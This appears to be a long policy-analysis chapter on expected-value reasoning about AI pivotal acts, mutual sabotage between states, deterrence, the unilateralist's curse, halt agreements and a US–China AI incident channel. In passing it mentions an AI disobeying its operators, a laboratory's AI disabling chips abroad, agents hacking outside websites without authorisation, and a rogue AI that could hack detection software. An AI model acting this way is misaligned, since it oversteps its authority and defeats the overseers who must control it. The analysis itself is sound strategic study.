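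The rule also applies to the rival's decision, which gives a leading state a way to protect itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. This would be very hard if those countries were certain that the United States was about to gain that power and wanted to use it, but they probably won't be. They may doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them, and they may expect any dominance to be temporary. Reassurance then only has to keep their fear below the point at which they would go to war. In the example with F = 100 and P = 10, increasing a frightened rival's N from 15 to 40 raises the chance of success it needs before attacking from 6 to 33 per cent.

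### When a failure goes unnoticed

The two-outcome rule treats every attempt that falls short as equally harmful. A covert attempt may instead fail without anybody noticing, which leaves the world roughly as it was, so a third outcome is worth N. If N = 40 and the chances are 30 per cent full success, 50 per cent partial and 20 per cent unnoticed failure, the attempt is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 43

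That is slightly better than not acting. If P falls from 10 to 0, the total is 38 and the attempt is slightly worse. A drop of four units in P, from 6 to 2, would also reverse the result, and no estimate of how a government would react to sabotage is that precise.

An unnoticed failure is worth N, the value of not acting, only if it stays unnoticed and doesn't mislead the saboteur. If the risk of late discovery or false confidence lowers its value from 40 to 25, the attempt as a whole is worth 40, the same as not acting.

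An estimate for a pivotal act should also include the outcome in which the AI disobeys and its operators lose everything. If 10 of the 50 percentage points assigned to a partial attempt are moved to this outcome, which is worth 0, the total falls only from 43 to 42. The drop is small because a partial attempt was already worth just 10 on a scale where extinction is 0. The chance of disobedience matters more to a planner who thinks an ordinary failure is less harmful. If a partial attempt were worth 35, moving the same 10 points would lower the total by 3.5.

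### Threats that would hurt whoever carries them out

A government that relies on deterrence hopes never to attack, but its rival can use the break-even rule to predict whether it would. Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of full success, with F = 100 and P = 10, so it is worth 37. If doing nothing is worth 50, carrying out the threat leaves the government 13 worse off. Once the threat has failed to stop the rival, the government has no reason to attack, and a rival that can work this out will carry on.

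Patell and Guest explain that in game theory, others believe a commitment because keeping it would be rational when the time came. The relevant N is therefore the one the government would expect after the rival had crossed the line. If it then expected only 15, an attack worth 37 would be rational and the threat believable. The threat becomes more credible as the rival gets closer to dominance, provided an attack could still succeed, and is least credible in the early years, when an attack would cause the longest delay.

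Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threatened country can weaken the threat further by promising massive retaliation, which lowers P for the attacker, or by protecting its projects, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so the United States might mistake a real one for a bluff.

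He suggests that China could show it was serious by climbing the escalation ladder step by step. Each step would show that China was willing to go that far, but a government that would never bomb a data centre might still launch a small cyberattack. The rival would therefore learn less from the lower rungs than the saboteur might hope.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on the same problem during the Cold War. An American threat to answer a small Soviet attack with all-out nuclear war was hard to believe, because the war would destroy the United States too. One solution was to station American troops in Europe as a "trip wire". An attack that killed them would draw the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not.

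*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that saying "I may act" is normally a weak threat, because it admits that you may not, and holding back then confirms that you prefer not to act. The exception is when the final decision isn't entirely yours. If two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

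He thought limited wars deterred partly in this way. A small war between great powers could grow into a general one through panic, a false alarm or a misread move, and neither side could completely rule this out. So a threat to fight a limited war could be potent even if the side making it didn't expect to win.

The risk has to be large enough to move the rival and small enough for the threatener to bear. Suppose the rival gains G by defying the threat and loses L if there is a war. It should give way if the risk of war, r, satisfies

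r > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 90, the rival gives way if the risk of war, r, is above 10 per cent. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the rival gives way and loses 90 in a war, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will go ahead whatever the risk. Making the threat is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × r × 90, which is positive only if r is below about 26 per cent. A threat of certain war would be worth −20. Any risk between 10 and 26 per cent is both effective and worth creating. If the chance of a stubborn rival were 60 per cent, the upper limit would be about 7 per cent and no risk would be suitable. Schelling admits that he is making a special assumption, that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

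This helps explain how sabotage could deter even if the victim could repair the damage in weeks. The victim would fear both the damage and what might follow if the two governments kept attacking each other. A government doesn't have to convince anyone that it would order missile strikes, because it might plausibly stumble into a war it would never choose.

The idea fits AI less well in other respects, first because the stakes may be too high. If a government thinks that coming second in the AI race would be as bad as a war, G equals L and it won't give way until the risk of war passes 50 per cent. A threatener that sees the stakes the same way might be willing to create that much risk. The threat would then be believable, but the two governments would face about an even chance of a war that neither wants.

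Complying with the threat could also take longer than in Schelling's example, where the boat stops rocking as soon as the other person rows. A rival that agreed to halt an AI project would have to prove that it had done so, and arranging inspections could take months. If the sabotage created a 1 per cent risk of war each week, the risk would add up to 23 per cent over six months of negotiation. A rival only ten weeks from superintelligence could ignore the threat and face a total risk of less than 10 per cent, so the most dangerous rival would have the least to fear.

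The rival also has to know what it could do to end the risk. The damage from anonymous sabotage may still deter it, but a developer whose training runs keep failing without explanation may not know which of its activities someone objects to, or whether stopping would help.

Finally, someone has to keep the risk moderate. Rendall and colleagues argue that the superpowers took decades to develop imperfect ways of managing the danger of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people. They expect an AI race to automate more of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that meant to create a 10 per cent risk might create a 40 per cent one without knowing it. Kristofer Seibt, writing for the US Army War College in August 2026, applied Schelling's idea to a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. He saw its appeal but considered it precarious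 because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders. Taiwan is an easier case than AI, since both governments can recognise an invasion.

Schelling's idea makes threats of sabotage somewhat more believable than the break-even rule alone suggests, but it does so by adding a risk of war to every partial attempt. A planner who uses it to defend the threat therefore has to subtract that war's expected harm from P.

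### When any one of several groups can act

The analysis so far has assumed a single planner. If several groups could each carry out a pivotal act, it will happen as soon as one of them decides in favour, and that group is likely to be the one that most overestimates the act's value.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model everybody wants what is best for everyone. Each group estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful and each of k groups has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them acts is

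1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If ten groups each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, even if no group is biased or selfish. This unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

The unilateralist's curse can also stop good actions when any one member of a group can block them. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that need every signatory to ratify. An AI treaty that needed all the major powers would have the same problem, so the curse counts against requiring everyone's agreement as well as against acting alone.

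Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which each group reduces its likelihood of acting alone until the excess disappears. The groups could share their information and reasoning, vote and abide by the result, or defer to existing laws and institutions. If they can't communicate, each could ask what it would believe if it knew that it was the most optimistic group. In one version of the model, where the errors are as large as the typical value of the actions, a group should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard errors above zero when there are two groups, and one standard error above zero when there are four. For a plan like those discussed here, exceeding the break-even probability by a percentage point or two would not be enough.

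Most of these remedies would be awkward for a laboratory planning a pivotal act, because sharing the plan could ruin it. The laboratory could still imagine how the others would vote. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out groups that thought the action a bad idea and therefore never developed the ability. For example, a poll of laboratories with a working plan to disable the world's chips would include only those that liked the idea enough to work on it.

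Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that many changes people now consider progress came from dissidents who acted against the views of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. A reply to their paper, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession about dissidents.

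History is a weak guide here. After a leaked document or an unpopular theory, everyone else is still free to respond, and the world can usually recover if the dissident was wrong. A pivotal act is irreversible by design, and Bostrom and colleagues say that irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

The model assumes actors who are trying to serve the common good, so it doesn't strictly apply to states that sabotage one another, but its arithmetic does. If three governments are watching the same harmless project and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one and attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 27 per cent.

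### Where expected value is a poor guide

The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a planner knows only that N is between 15 and 70, the break-even probability is between 6 and 67 per cent, so an estimated 35 per cent chance of success doesn't show whether acting is better than not acting. According to MIRI's essay on deterrence, uncertainty about the speed of AI development, the effect of sabotage and the likelihood of escalation makes a clear cost-benefit analysis extremely difficult.

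Planners can choose a best guess for each number and accept the answer, or they can try every combination that seems defensible and trust the answer only if it is the same each time. A commenter on *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for something close to the second approach. Limited information is consistent with many different sets of probabilities, and the commenter doubts that a conclusion means much unless it follows from all of them. Few large decisions would meet this standard, and it doesn't tell planners what to do when the sets lead to different answers. But it does stop them from choosing the combination that supports what they already wanted to do.

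Assigning a very large value to full success without adjusting the other values can make the break-even probability too low. Suppose somebody values full success at 10,000 because it would secure a vast future, but leaves P at 10 and N at 40. The break-even probability falls to 0.3 per cent, which would justify almost any attempt. But the same future could also follow from not acting or from a partial attempt. If the chance is 40 per cent without acting and 10 per cent after a partial attempt, N is about 4,000 and P is about 1,000. The break-even probability is then 33 per cent again.

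The errors may also be correlated. The 65 per cent figure for ten groups assumes that they make their mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same arguments and often know one another. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a persuasive bad argument misleads all ten, and that otherwise each errs independently, often enough to keep its total chance of error at 10 per cent. The chance that at least one acts wrongly falls to about 45 per cent, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that all ten are wrong together, and then sharing information or holding a vote would not help. Agreement among ten laboratories about a pivotal act may therefore provide hardly more evidence than the judgement of one.

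Errors within a single estimate can also be correlated. Someone who is too pessimistic about AI in general may set N too low and also overestimate what the AI carrying out the act could do, and both mistakes make the attempt look better than it is.

The last weakness concerns losses that nobody can undo. A government that decides not to attack this year can attack next year, but it can't take back an attack. The proper comparison is therefore often between acting now and waiting. Suppose an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of full success and is worth 46, while N, the value of not acting, averages 40 because it is equally likely to be 65 or 15. Suppose also that the planner will learn which within a year. A planner who waits will do nothing if N is 65 and make the attempt if N is 15. Waiting is worth (65 + 46)/2, or about 56, which is more than the 46 from acting now.

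The case for waiting depends on the opportunity lasting. Acting now would be better if a year's delay cut the chance of success from 40 per cent to below about 19 per cent. Yudkowsky, who thinks the first developer will have only a short time to act, would say that waiting a year could mean losing the opportunity altogether. Someone who expects slower progress has a reason to wait even if they accept all his other numbers.

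## Changing a plan so that a partial attempt does less harm

Making a partial outcome less harmful can justify a large drop in the chance of full success. For example, an attempt with a 33 per cent chance of full success, valued at 100, and a 67 per cent chance of a partial outcome, valued at 10, has an expected value of about 40. If a change to the plan raised the value of the partial outcome to 30, the chance of full success could fall to 14 per cent without lowering the expected value.

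Anyone proposing such a change should therefore say what would happen if it were only half carried out and how much strength it gives up. They should also say whether it makes a failed attack less harmful or only makes an attack less likely. Preventing attacks is valuable, but it doesn't help once an attack has failed.

### Spreading the work over many actors

Critch, who objects to pivotal acts because of the distrust they cause, proposes a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies bring about the same outcome through separate steps. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure and uses a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed all of this, it would be a pivotal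 act. Critch thinks the shared version is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He admits that it takes more coordination, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

In his example, a more secure internet would protect people from ordinary criminals even if nobody ever built an emitter, whereas emitters without reliable detection would destroy equipment by mistake. One commenter compared emitters to missiles, and asked what a system based in the United States would do if it suspected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Another pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a capable AI could probably hack it. If governments improve security first, then develop detection that several of them can check, and leave any means of shutting down computers until last, they can stop after either of the first two stages and still be better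 off.

A pivotal process might also cover only some countries. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 5 per cent chance per year of producing a dangerous AI, and the process removes the risk in five of them. The yearly risk falls from 40 per cent to 23 per cent, but the chance of at least one dangerous AI within ten years is still 92 per cent. A partial process gives the world more time, as a partial pivotal act might, without attacking anybody. But any large country can refuse to join.

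### Whether MAIM's safeguards soften a failed attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several measures to keep mutual sabotage from escalating. Governments would declare an escalation ladder, developers would put large data centres in remote places, and countries would inspect one another's projects. Joint off-switches would let governments halt a project together without attacking it.

| Measure | Effect on the chance of an attack | Effect on the harm if an attack fails | What half of it produces |
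|---|---|---|---|
| Declared ladder | Lowers it if the rival believes the threat | Lowers it if the rival recognises a mild attack as limited | One side's list, which the other may read as a plan of attack |
| Remote data centres | May raise it, because a strike kills fewer people | Lowers it for bombing, but not for cyberattack | Some dangerous sites remain near cities |
| Inspections | Lowers it, because there are fewer false alarms | Changes little if the victim expels the inspectors | Suspicion about the sites that inspectors can't visit |
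| Joint off-switches | Lowers it, because governments have a peaceful way to halt a project | Changes little if a government attacks anyway | Some projects stop and others continue |

Only the remote data centres directly reduce the physical damage, and they might also make a strike more tempting. If moving them cut the harm from a strike from 60 to 40 units but raised the chance of one from 10 to 15 per cent, the expected harm would stay at 6. Moving a data centre also doesn't protect a hospital whose software runs there. To protect such customers, developers would have to separate their most dangerous work from everyday services. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited data-centre growth in November's midterm elections, and that opposition may push new American sites away from towns anyway.

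Inspections help mainly by preventing attacks on harmless projects. In the earlier example, an intelligence service raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If inspectors could clear nine in ten of the harmless projects, fewer than ten false alarms would remain, and more than four-fifths of all alarms would be correct. After a failed attack, both sides would need inspectors even more, to establish what survived and what the victim was doing with it. Iran shut inspectors out of its sites after they were bombed. Governments could agree in advance that inspections, perhaps by a neutral country, would continue after an attack, but a victim that feared a second strike would have reason to break the agreement.

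A joint off-switch would do less harm if it failed than anything else on the list. If governments ordered a halt and the switch didn't work, no buildings would have been destroyed, and they would know that the switch was broken or that the developer had tampered with it. But a joint off-switch would be hard to build. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI point out that remote methods of checking chips are at an early stage, and that owners could probably evade them if nobody knew where the chips were. Governments would also have to decide who could use the switch, since either side could halt a harmless project to gain a lead if it could act alone, and the country racing ahead could refuse if both had to agree.

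The escalation ladder would do more to limit the harm from a failed attack if it also included steps for de-escalation. Governments could state what a rival would have to do to end the sabotage, and how soon the saboteur would then stop. Otherwise the rival knows what might happen next but not how to end the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So most of the measures that make MAIM safer need the rival's cooperation. A frightened government in a hurry would probably end up without these measures, with little more than a threat of sabotage.

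### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities themselves.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and about signs of misuse or loss of control.
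3. It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient, by dispersing and defending data centres, protecting critical infrastructure, and preparing people and services to keep working through a disruption.

Resilience is the centre of the strategy, and even partial resilience is clearly worth having. If a country protects half its power stations, those stations are safer, and no rival has a new reason to attack. The danger comes from adopting some parts of the strategy without the others. If the United States defended its data centres and invested heavily but delayed the promises the strategy calls for, China would see a rival preparing to race without fear of being stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against this kind of hardening for that reason. American leaders would do better to make the promises first,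 although China might not believe them.

Mazarr also wants each country to keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. This should make attacks rarer, but a failed attack would be worse for whoever tried it. In that respect his plan has the opposite effect to moving data centres to remote places.

His strategy gives up the ability to stop a rival from building superintelligence. He accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and bring a series of separate dangers rather than one sudden loss of power. For example, someone might try to make a pathogen with an AI's help, or a model might cause harm by itself, and attacking another country's data centres would not solve either problem. He acknowledges that leaders' perceptions matter as much as the facts, and that a single profound threshold could change the situation. In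 that case, a resilient country would be better prepared to absorb the shock but would have no plan for preventing it.

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, also draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. They say the strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race to advanced AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A government that completed only half of it would have some protection and would not have attacked anyone, though a rival might see the military half as preparation for war.

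Some of the benefits may grow over time. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson uses scenarios to explore how even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. For example, if a country's economy grew 1 per cent a year faster than its rival's because AI accidents disrupted it less, it would gain about 22 per cent on the rival in twenty years. But Jackson's scenarios are set in a world where AI accidents are normal and countries recover from them, so we can learn little from them about a rival with superintelligence.

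Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience can be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour attackers so strongly that nobody can afford to defend against them. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers may be ready first. If advanced AI led to twenty dangerous new technologies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance that no defence works, the chance that at least one had no working defence would be 64 per cent. So although half-built resilience does no harm, it may not protect against the worst threats unless it is complete.

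### How a halt agreement would respond to a violation

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence by limiting large training runs and banning some research. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for secret violations. If a country openly built a dangerous AI or refused to join, the coalition would first restrict its access to chips and chipmaking machines. If that failed, members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting or slowing the project. The later steps could look much like MAIM's ladder, except that members would have agreed on the rule beforehand.

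Early detection would give the milder steps more time to work. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside monitored sites, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors who found a few dozen hidden chips could deal with them long before anyone needed to consider a strike.

Incomplete enforcement would still delay other developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

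A fixed limit on chips would also protect people much less over time if secret research continued. If past trends continued, better algorithms would cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, a job that once took 10,000 chips would take about 120.

The proposal leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep the benefits of current AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a violator build superintelligence quickly. If members gave up the chips and the factories that make them, they might have a decade or more to respond to a violation, but fewer countries would be likely to join. Under the more acceptable agreement, sanctions may work too slowly, and members would then have to choose between force and doing nothing.

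The hardest case is a violation by the United States or China, because they would be the founding members of the council that governs the agreement. If one cheated, the other would face nearly the same choice as under MAIM, but with better evidence and a rule that the violator had accepted. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to choose between accepting the risk of a rival's secret project and leaving the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves. Leaving would restart the race, and both sides would distrust any future agreement.

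They also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Each stage would be useful even if the next one never came, and governments could practise resolving small disputes before facing a serious violation.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China took a small step of this kind in September 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI", and expected the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two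 countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place in the form they had planned. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before travelling to China that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

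Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details about their content or when the governments would negotiate them. The presidents' conversation could count as the promised exchange. Late-November reports mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor a working channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

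Much about the channel was undecided shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the case for having a channel. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites without authorisation. If AI agents did the same to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, LaRoche writes, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

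A telephone line alone wouldn't provide much assurance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival sabotaged a failed training run, and the rival calls to deny it. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would do so perhaps 95 per cent of the time, so the denial lowers the estimate only to 29 per cent. Suppose the rival also supplies records that an innocent government could produce 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 20 per cent of the time. The estimate then falls to about 10 per cent. The two governments would therefore also need to agree, before any incident, on how to exchange evidence.

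The channel would help more when a government has something to admit. If a laboratory's AI began disabling chips in other countries, its home government could say it had not ordered this, explain what it was doing to stop it, and ask for help. After an open but limited strike, the attacker could say it planned no further strikes, but the victim would have little reason to believe it. Covert saboteurs would gain almost nothing, because they can't use the channel honestly without revealing themselves.

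The rivalry continues despite this modest step. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, quoted in The Straits Times, said an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Too gentle to stop a determined racer

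Promises, inspections and hotlines work on governments that are willing to stop. A government set on building superintelligence could ignore the calls, put up with the sanctions and carry on. If its AI then escaped its control, another country's resilience might not save anybody. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations could say that these plans do little harm when they fail only because they never put much pressure on the rival.

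Hendrycks and Khoja argue for deterrence on similar grounds. They think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts unless somebody could detect violations and stop them from succeeding. The threat of sabotage already gives states some power to do this. They also think states would rather have visibility and leverage over one another's projects than run an all-out race that each side treats as a national emergency. Without deterrence, they expect a secretive race between heavily protected projects, which could lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

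Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an agreement nobody can enforce won't hold back a determined racer. Their claim that the alternative to MAIM is uncontrolled escalation is less well supported. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments were negotiating about AI, and there was no public evidence that either had sabotaged the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that these talks are the kind of cooperation they want, and that neither government yet believes the other is close to superintelligence. A few months of diplomacy is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

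The choice depends heavily on how likely the rival is to be determined to race. Suppose a strong plan, such as a credible threat of sabotage, is worth 50 against a determined rival but only 30 against a hesitant one, because it provokes a rival that might have held back. Suppose a gentle plan is worth 15 against a determined rival and 80 against a hesitant one. The gentle plan is then better if the rival has less than about a 59 per cent chance of being determined.

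If the chance is 50 per cent, the gentle plan is worth 47.5 and the strong one 40. A planner who could find out which kind of rival it faced before choosing would average 65. Players in the "Two Moonshots" exercise, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, wanted similar information. They thought the US government should be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it a lasting advantage.

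Starting with the gentle plan is one way to learn about the rival, through inspections and talks, and a government can usually move from talks to threats more easily than from sabotage to talks. But waiting uses up time that may be short, and it may also remove the strong option altogether. If both countries spent several years dispersing and defending their data centres, as Mazarr would like, neither could return to MAIM, because the protection would have made the sabotage too weak.

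### A checklist for planners

Before anyone approves a plan, somebody who didn't help to write it should ask for written answers on five points:

1. Stopping points: at which stages can the operators stop, who can order them to, and would each stage leave people better or worse off than if the operators had never begun?
2. Reversibility: which effects could the operators undo, and how soon? A government can lift a ban on chip sales, but it can't restore a destroyed data centre or the trust it lost by attacking one.
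3. Advance notice: does the rival know what would provoke action and how to avoid it? Giving notice of a rule costs little surprise, while giving notice of a particular attack lets the rival prepare for it.
4. A channel to the other side: have both governments tested it, does someone with authority answer, and what evidence can they exchange over it?
5. A stated response to being caught: what will the operators admit, what will they stop doing, and what will they offer the people they harmed? If the plan depends on denial, its authors should also say what they will do when nobody believes them.
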